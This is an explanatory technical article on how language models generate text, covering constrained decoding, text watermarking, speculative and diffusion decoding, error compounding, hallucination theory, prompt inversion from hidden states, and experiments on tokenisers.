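For 100, the values of Z are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Dividing the original probability of 1/8 by their product gives 1/2. Constrained decoding therefore favours texts that pass through points where the model gave valid tokens little total probability.

The distortion can be much larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a text that should have a probability of 1/17 gets 1/2. An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model goes on to finish validly, but calculating that chance takes too much computation. Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to estimate it from the checker's internal state and the candidate token. On average, the program brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution, by a standard measure of divergence, and generation took at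 most 1.25 times as long as with plain masking.

Token boundaries cause a separate problem, which *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls token misalignment. The rules of a format describe symbols such as brackets and quotation marks, but one token may contain several symbols or only part of one. A JSON answer often ends with a quotation mark and a closing brace, which many vocabularies store as a single token. A checker that handles one symbol at a time would forbid that token and force the model to write the two characters separately, a sequence that was rare in its training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such misalignment can significantly lower accuracy. An incomplete checker does similar harm. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a checker that covered only part of the programming language TypeScript pushed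 models towards unlikely programs, and fewer of the programs worked.

A strict format can also keep a model from working through a problem before it answers. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON field with the answer. It returned 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. When the model first wrote a free draft, and constrained decoding applied only to the final answer, it returned 14. On school mathematics problems, drafting first raised the accuracy of a model with a billion weights from 15.2% to 39.0%.

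Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to the values of Z. With a draft in the context, the model already gives the required symbols high probability, so masking changes little. But the draft also contains the working, which would help on such problems even without a required format, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that each field's name also influences its value, because the name enters the context first.

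### Text watermarking

Sampling needs random numbers, and a developer can choose where they come from. In an illustration by Raschka (2026), sampling with the seed 42 always picks "overcast" after "cold and", while the seed 99 always gives "grey". A text watermark computes the seed from a secret key and the last few tokens. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a text matches them more often than expected by chance.

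In a simple scheme based on a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a fixed function turns the key and the recent tokens into a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the token with the highest value of uᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the token's probability. If uᵢ is 0.3 for "grey", 0.8 for "overcast", 0.6 for "wet" and 0.9 for "purple", the results are about 0.11, 0.51, 0.01 and almost zero, so the software picks "overcast". Across many contexts, it picks each token at a rate exactly equal to the token's probability.

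A detector tests a text by recomputing u for each token in it. In ordinary text these numbers average 0.5. In watermarked text, a token chosen with probability p has an average u of 1/(1 + p), which is 0.75 for "overcast" at 0.33 but only 0.5 for a token the model was certain of. This kind of watermark can therefore be detected only if the model was uncertain of some of the tokens.

Another approach changes the probabilities themselves. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes schemes that use the key to divide the vocabulary into a green and a red list at each step and add a fixed amount to the logits of green tokens. If "overcast" is the only green token in the example and the amount is 1, its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.57. The test is simple because the detector counts green tokens, but changing the probabilities can lower the quality of the text.

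Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament between them, with scores based on the watermarking key and the recent tokens. Google DeepMind tested it on part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

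Anthropic made the change because Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. It started with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that the deadline for older models was 2 December and that OpenAI's efforts focused mainly on images and audio. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, some as old as Opus 3. Only selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can use the detector.

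Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses. Short texts contain too few choices for a reliable result. Code and factual statements contain few real choices for their length, and there is usually no real choice after "2 + 2 =". If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's text, the changed words may be too few to detect. A positive result also can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

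Light editing by a user probably won't remove the watermark, but a full rewrite will. Each seed depends on the preceding tokens, so replacing one word also spoils the test for the next few. Huo and colleagues put SynthID in their lowest robustness class, with under 30% of texts detected after whole paragraphs were paraphrased, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their own method ties the seed to the meaning of each sentence and detected up to 90%, but it generates about 47 tokens for every token it keeps. Someone without the key doesn't know which words carry the signal, so, as Raschka notes, they would have to change many words to remove it, which could make the writing worse.

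### Several tokens per step

Speculative decoding, which the first section introduced, can produce several tokens per forward pass of the main model without changing the distribution of its output. A small draft model proposes a token from its own distribution q, and the main model computes its distribution p for the same position. The software accepts the proposed token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to p − q, using only tokens for which p is larger than q. The table shows an example in which the draft model gives "grey" and "purple" too much probability.

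| Token | Main model, p | Draft model, q | Accepted drafts | Replacements | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| overcast | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| wet | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| purple | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

For each token, accepted drafts contribute the smaller of p and q to the probability, and replacements contribute the rest of p. The total is therefore p, however bad the draft model is. A bad draft model only slows generation, because the software rejects more of its tokens.

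The speedup comes from checking several drafted tokens in one forward pass, much as in training. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance. The software keeps the tokens before the first rejection and replaces the rejected one. If all four pass, it adds a fifth token from the main model. This gives an average of 3.4 tokens per pass of the main model. The proof assumes that the software follows the acceptance rule strictly, so the guarantee no longer holds if a developer accepts near misses to save time.

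Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from the same hidden state, but separate predictions may not fit together. If a sentence could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, two independent draws produce "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. Developers can avoid this by treating the extra tokens as drafts and checking them as described above. Mandt's parallel design, described in the first section, also solves the problem.

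Diffusion language models work on a whole stretch of text at once. In one common version, every position starts blank. The network predicts all the blanks in one pass, the software keeps the most probable predictions, and the next pass uses them to fill in more blanks. More passes make the words fit together better but take longer. Continuous versions start with vectors of random numbers instead, refine them, and convert them into tokens at the end.

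Rules that depend on the preceding tokens don't transfer directly to diffusion models, which may settle the end of a sentence before the beginning. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) presents a way to impose a format on the output of such models. With this method, they did about as well on 70 JSON tasks as constrained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In late 2026, diffusion models compete mainly on speed, and autoregressive models remain the standard where quality matters most.

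### Fewer controls for users

Anyone who runs an open model can set all of these rules, but users of recent Claude models can no longer set some of them. Since Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic has made several models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, return an error when a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also return this error. In August, Anthropic also removed the three settings from the main functions of its Python software library.

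A developer can therefore no longer request greedy decoding from these models to make answers more repeatable, or raise the temperature to make them more varied. Outside researchers can't repeat La Rosa's temperature test on them either. Fixed settings do make watermarking easier. Anthropic warns that non-default values can make the watermark unreliable on six older Claude models that still accept them. But the restriction began four months before Anthropic announced the watermark, so watermarking may not be the reason for the restriction.

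Developers can still impose a format, cap the length of an answer and change the prompt. They can also set an effort level, which influences how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic calls effort the primary control for steering Opus 5. Unlike temperature, effort has no published formula, so developers can't calculate its effect on a given answer in advance.

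## What mathematics says about generating one token at a time

Predicting only the next token does not limit what a language model could write, although some critics argue that it prevents the model from planning or reasoning. Any source of text, such as a grandmaster annotating chess games, gives each possible text some probability, and this determines the probability of each next token given the tokens before it. If a model computed exactly those conditional probabilities and decoding sampled from them, it would produce each text as often as the grandmaster does. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the chain rule guarantees this for every distribution over texts.

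Finding the right probabilities can take a lot of work. A careful mathematician would continue "The smallest prime factor of 8,633 is" with 89, so a perfect predictor has to do a calculation to give 89 nearly all the probability. The first page of a detective novel may likewise depend on who turns out to be the murderer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

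But the chain rule only guarantees that a perfect predictor exists. A real transformer may be unable to compute that predictor's probabilities in one forward pass. Training may also fail to find them, or the training data may lack the facts they depend on. Small errors may also add up over a long text.

### The limits of one forward pass

A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token. A plain 40-layer model performs 40 rounds of attention whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million, and GLM-5.4, which repeats some of its layers, performs 106. A longer prompt gets more computation, but the extra work happens in parallel at different positions.

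*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple gates, including gates that output the majority of their inputs, can solve without getting deeper as the input grows, though they may get wider. Adding a long list of numbers is in TC⁰ because much of the work can happen at once.

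If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, several simple-looking problems are outside TC⁰. One is simulating finite-state machines, which read symbols one by one and are always in one of a fixed number of states. Following five cups through a long series of shuffles is an example. Another is deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route between two places.

These results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give a maximum length for any actual model. A network could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds. A 40-layer model may well have enough layers to do this, if it learns the method in training.

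Reasoning tokens remove the fixed limit, because each forward pass can start from the result of the previous one. In the cups example, the model can write down the new order after every shuffle, so it only has to work out one shuffle at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the gain depends on the number of reasoning tokens.

| Reasoning tokens for a prompt of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
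| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory, which still excludes the one-way streets |
| About n | Every finite-state machine |
| About n² | Routes through one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

To prove the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal construct weights that make a transformer carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. The construction uses idealised attention and a slightly modified network design. It doesn't show that training would find such weights, and the computation could need far too many tokens to be practical.

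An example from Kalai and colleagues combines this limit with the effects of tokenisation. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which a tokeniser may split into D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

### Do errors compound?

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 200 steps it is 0.13. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

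The same formula also gives a more hopeful result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

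The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the result. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version also assumes that only one response is correct. This last assumption suits a calculation but not most writing, where "overcast" is as acceptable as "grey".

After an early error, the wrong token stays in the text, but the model can correct itself and continue from the right value. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes such an error as one that the model cannot roll back. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and each step after an error has a 20% chance of repairing it. The chance that the work is currently correct then settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), about 95%, however long the text gets. Without repairs, it would fall towards zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that outside software can check the output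 and backtrack, as long as the model is usually right at each step.

The assumption that errors are independent is just as doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies to LeCun that a transformer attends to its own earlier output, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall as a sequence goes on. The paper also argues that if errors compounded uniformly, taking the most common of several answers would not improve accuracy. This second argument is weak, because if 37% of the answers are right and the wrong ones are all different, the most common answer is still right.

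*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) relates the decline in accuracy to how strongly later tokens depend on earlier ones. If every token depends at least slightly on all the earlier ones, accuracy falls exponentially under the paper's assumptions. If tokens depend only on their neighbours, the paper proves that accuracy falls no faster than exponentially, so the decline may be slower.

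Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply without reasoning tokens. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

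To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect when the history was correct. As the share of wrong answers rose, every model made more new mistakes, and being larger didn't prevent this. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the new mistakes weren't just old ones carried forward. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text treats a history full of errors as a pattern to continue.

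*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this kind of feedback with a formula. If the first step has error rate q and earlier errors raise later rates in proportion to a constant c, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the error rate reaches 7% by step 100. The paper doesn't fit the formula to data, so these values are only an illustration.

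Reasoning removed the effect in Sinha and colleagues' test. Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning tokens were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that don't reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

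Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning tokens, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six. The TC⁰ limit doesn't explain this, because a transformer with suitable weights could do the whole sum in parallel. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about 0.01% per step, a hundredth of the 1% rate in the 0.99¹⁰⁰ example.

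So errors in the context can make further errors more likely, which is worse than the formula assumes, but both the error rate and the size of this effect depend on the model. The test is limited because real tasks allow many possible actions, and its measure of task success gave the model no credit for later repairing a mistake.

### When true prefixes fail to teach planning

The compounding argument assumes that training produces an accurate next-token predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple task in which it doesn't. Several separate paths lead out from a central node, and the prompt lists all the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal. If the links are 7→3, 3→9, 9→4, 7→5, 5→2 and 2→8, the start is 7 and the goal is 8, the model should write 7, 5, 2, 8.

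The only hard choice is the node after 7, which a model could easily find by tracing the path back from 8. But in training, the context always contains the true path so far. Once it includes 5, the model can find 2 by looking up the link that begins with 5, without using the goal. It quickly learns to predict the later nodes this way, and their loss then provides no training signal for learning to trace the path backwards.

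The first choice is then the only source of information about the right method, and a method with one faulty step predicts that choice no better than a guess. If each of five steps has ten candidate operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and the loss on the first choice does not improve until all five steps are right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under stated assumptions, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

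The researchers trained transformers and a different type of network, Mamba, on up to 200,000 examples until the models fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d paths, the models found the right path about once in d attempts, the same as guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed its path to the end, even if it didn't lead to the goal. Even small models trained from scratch could solve the task when they were taught to write the path backwards, from goal to start.

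Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking software could recover a plan from a model trained in the original order. This is too strong even for their own task, because a program could keep sampling until a path ended at the goal, which would take about d attempts. But the number of attempts would soon become impractical in a problem with many such choices.

Other ways of training can avoid the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true path in the input with uninformative tokens, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that the results were inconsistent. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary next-token training but added a randomly chosen later piece of the path to the training data as a hint. Models trained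 this way solved longer versions of the task. Next-token prediction alone therefore does not explain the failure, which also depends on how the training text is arranged.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels cause a similar problem, because an author may plan a backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict appears first on the page. They did not test this. A later section describes evidence that large models do prepare some words in advance.

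### Why models state falsehoods

A language model can also be wrong because it never had the information. Researchers call a model's plausible false statements hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted closely to text will produce some hallucinations even if all its training text is true.

The proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, with |V| and |E| texts in them. The model serves as a judge by accepting a text if its probability is above 1/|E|. Half of the test consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half of random errors. If the judge is wrong on a share err_iiv of the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the probability err that the model generates an error satisfies

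err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the true one, and is wrong on half the test. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

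The bound is useful only when errors greatly outnumber valid texts and δ is small. Next-token training tends to make δ small, because if the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would lower the loss. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because real text often gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucinations inevitable only for base models. Post-training can reduce them by giving up calibration.

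For facts that follow no pattern, they derive a second bound from sr, the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With δ at zero, the correction terms lower the guaranteed error rate to about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

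In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that later experiments largely support the link with facts that appear once. They also note that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear in many places. They attribute this to neural networks storing such details less reliably than a database would, a cause the second bound doesn't cover.

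*Innovation* (2026) questions what counts as a falsehood in Kalai and Vempala's earlier theory. In that theory, a statement is a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it, so a true statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 proof avoids this by letting the researcher decide which texts are errors, but it still assumes that someone can make that decision.

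To explain why hallucinations persist after post-training, Kalai and colleagues look at how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this kind of grading. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, each error loses three points, so the 30% guess would lose 1.8 points on average.

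The 2026 paper tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with four leading models. As a safeguard, each model answered each question twice and gave no final answer if the two differed. The table gives GPT-5's average scores.

| GPT-5 | No penalty for errors | One point off per error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring rule not stated | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Not stated, with safeguard | 0.42 | 0.28 |
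| Scoring rule stated | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Stated, with safeguard | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Under ordinary grading, adding the safeguard would lower accuracy by seven points. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two instead of declining, and accuracy no longer fell. Kalai and colleagues found the same pattern in all four models. At penalties of three and nine points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

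The experiment shows that whether a safeguard looks worthwhile can depend on the grading rule. It didn't involve training models under the two rules, so how much of the problem comes from grading is still unknown. In its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

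### Different prompts, different hidden states

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that if a transformer's training starts from random weights and runs for any finite number of gradient descent steps, then with probability one every two different prompts give different hidden states at the last position. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. The result holds even though many operations inside a transformer can turn different inputs into the same output.

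The proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the weights. The operations in a standard transformer are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights have no chance of being in it. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that weights that start out random still have no chance of being in that set after gradient descent.

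A developer can deliberately create exceptions, for example by giving two tokens identical embedding vectors so that swapping them changes nothing. Real computers also round numbers, which the proof ignores, so the researchers looked for collisions directly. They compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models. For two models they also added every possible next token to the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions, and lower numerical precision caused none in the models they tested.

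The result matters for privacy because prompts can be recovered from hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues did this by trying candidate tokens at the first position until one matched the hidden state there, then moving to the next position. They tested 100 prompts of 20 tokens each on GPT-2 Small and recovered every one exactly, in an average of 28 seconds. The method requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position, so someone who sees only the reply cannot use it.

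*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to next-token distributions, with the same caveat about rounding. So even a small change to a prompt, such as an extra space, should change the probabilities at least slightly.

The output is still hard to predict. Encryption with a fixed key also turns every message into a different code, but nobody can guess the code by looking at the message. The theorem guarantees that two hidden states differ, but not how much they differ or how that affects the next token. Two prompts may lead to probabilities of 0.54 and 0.53 for "grey", and greedy decoding will then choose "grey" for both. If "grey" and "overcast" are almost tied, an equally small difference can change the word and everything that follows, so in general you have to run the model to find out what it will generate.

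## Experiments that change the tokeniser

A model that had learned the probabilities of text perfectly would give a string the same probability whatever its tokeniser. Real models are imperfect, and the tokeniser affects where they make errors. This effect is hard to measure because released models with different tokenisers also differ in size, training text and post-training.

Studying released models one at a time doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) ran four models on seven tasks and scored each input by how badly the tokeniser had broken up its words. By their best score, the inputs a model got wrong were significantly more broken up in 17 of 28 combinations of model and task. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to decide whether a sentence about ostriches putting their heads into the sand implied that they "bury"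 them there. It wrongly answered no, but answered yes when "bury", which takes two tokens, was replaced with "hide", which takes one. However, rare words are more likely to be split and may also be harder to understand, and the best score depends partly on how low a probability the model assigned to the pieces. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation, and call tokenisation a weak cause of errors.

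To get closer to a cause, researchers have to train models themselves.

### The edge of the vocabulary

If byte-pair encoding stops at 32,000 entries, the next string in line is almost as frequent as the last one added, but the model reads it as two tokens instead of one. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used this arbitrary cut-off as an experiment. Nothing else about the strings changes abruptly there, so a sudden jump in the model's predictions must come from the vocabulary. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students just above and just below a pass mark.

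Lesci and colleagues ran their tokeniser past the vocabulary cut-off to find which strings it would have added next. They trained a model with 57 million weights, excluding embeddings, and recorded the log-probability it gave each string where that string occurs in unseen text. They then fitted a line to the strings in a window of 5,000 around the cut-off, allowing for a jump at the cut-off. Strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings just outside. This gap of 2.88 is in natural logarithms, so being in the vocabulary made a string 17 to 18 times as probable. WordPiece, another way of building a vocabulary, gave a similar gap of 2.51.

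Some gap is inevitable before training, because a model that gives all 32,000 tokens equal probability gives a one-token string a probability of 1/32,000 and a two-token string the square of that, a gap of about 10.4 in natural-log probability. Training should remove this gap. It fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps, but then grew slowly until training ended at step 50,000, even though the model's predictions were improving overall.

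The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, possibly because strings at that cut-off appear more often in training. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the bias could help explain why language models favour short outputs and do worse in languages whose words take more tokens. They didn't test either idea, and they trained their models only on English.

### Fourteen tokenisers in one design

The cut-off design measures the effect of single vocabulary entries. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) compared whole tokenisers by training 14 models of about a billion weights, each with a different existing tokeniser. The models had the same network design, the same mix of training text in five languages and the same number of training tokens. A token shared by two tokenisers also started with the same random vector in both models.

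The researchers chose 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", that almost all the models got right. Native speakers translated them into Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi and altered them as real users might. For example, they typed Turkish on an English keyboard, so that "ş" became "s", left out optional accents, or made spelling mistakes. Including smaller sets on arithmetic and science, the test has about 5,000 items. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model lost, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. Rows are named after tokenisers, so the GPT-4o row, for example, is a billion-weight model that uses GPT-4o's tokeniser.

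| Tokeniser | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Decorative Unicode letters | Average, all categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TokenMonster | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 14% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 19% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 15% | 24% | 59% | 26% |
| Tekken | 14% | 21% | 54% | 27% |
| Mean of all 14 | 15% | 21% | 53% | 24% |

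Twelve of the 14 averages lie between 22% and 26%, so the choice of tokeniser usually made little difference to overall robustness. It mattered much more for some kinds of text. XGLM's tokeniser converts decorative letters to plain ones before it splits the text, which explains its 11%, but a model that uses it can't write decorative letters either. Typing errors outside English did more damage because they can change how a whole phrase splits. When a space is misplaced in the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("number of days"), Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits the phrase into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". In a byte tokeniser, the same mistake changes only a byte or two.

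TokenMonster did best, although it has only 32,000 entries and its developer built it from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. Unlike many tokenisers, it treats "hello" with and without a space in front as the same word. However, its model was less accurate on the unaltered questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rarely falls far below chance, so a model that starts lower has less accuracy to lose.

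The 14 tokenisers differ in size, algorithm, splitting rules and source text, so the experiment can't show which of these features caused a difference. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text this represented ranged from about 100 gigabytes for ByT5's tokeniser to 471 for Gemma 2's. To check whether this affected the results, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on the original questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness.

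### Tokens as training targets

A tokeniser also determines how much a model has to work out in one forward pass. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied this with three-digit addition in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. If every number up to 999 is a single token, a model that reads "347 + 231 =" has to produce 578 in one step. If every digit is a token, the model takes three steps and can use the digits it has already written.

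The training loss also differs, although a random guess at the whole answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right in both formats. With a single token the loss is −log p(578), so probability placed on 579, which has two correct digits, counts no more than probability placed on 112, which has none. With separate digits the loss has one term per digit, so training rewards each correct digit and corrects each wrong one.

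Ordinary models use one tokeniser for both reading and writing, so it is impossible to tell which of the two matters. Baeumel and colleagues separated them by training small four-layer transformers on all four combinations of input and output format. They wrote the numbers backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. Carries then move in the direction of writing, and the model never needs a digit it hasn't reached yet. They trained each combination from ten random starts and computed the loss only on the answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best saved versions for each combination.

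| The model reads | The model writes | Correct sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% |
| Digits | One token | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | One token | 85.3% |

Models that output digits learned quickly and reliably, whether they read digits or whole numbers. Models that output a single token learned less reliably with either kind of input. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output format drives the difference. The stronger evidence for this is how reliably training succeeded from different random starts and what the models had computed before producing any output. The table supports it less clearly, because among the best versions that output one token, those that read digits were almost 14 points more accurate than those that read whole numbers.

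The researchers applied probes, simple classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from hidden states, at the equals sign, just before the first digit of the answer. In models that wrote the answer as a single token, probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. In models that wrote it digit by digit, probes could recover the units digit, which came first, but did little better than the 10% expected by chance on the other two.

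This is consistent with the loss, which doesn't reward a model at the equals sign for having the later digits ready. But sometimes the first digit depends on the later ones. In 347 + 285 = 632, the hundreds digit is 6 instead of 5 because of a carry from the tens. Baeumel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with numbers written in the normal order. The table shows how often probes could read the second and third digits in advance in models that wrote digits.

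| The model reads | Second digit, units first | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, units first | Third digit, normal order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

So the models did work ahead when the current digit required it, but they did so less for the more distant digit. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a model could hold it in a form the probe can't detect.

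The result also affects how to read comparisons between released models. Llama 3 groups digits and Qwen 2 separates them, so the two models trained on numbers split in different ways. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different formats without mentioning the difference.

### Models that read bytes

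A byte model has no learned vocabulary. It reads and writes single bytes, so it receives every letter of an English word. The disadvantage is that its sequences are longer. The subword tokenisers that most models use typically produce one token for every four or five bytes, so a byte model has to process four or five times as many positions to read the same text, and take four or five times as many steps to write it.

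One solution is to group the bytes inside the network. In the Byte Latent Transformer (2024), a few layers encode the bytes into groups called patches, a large transformer processes the patches, and a few more layers turn the result back into bytes. A separate small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch starts wherever the prediction is uncertain. Text that is hard to predict is therefore split into many short patches and gets more computation than predictable text, such as the end of a long word. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* that this rule can become unstable on very repetitive text, such as a list of multiple-choice questions.

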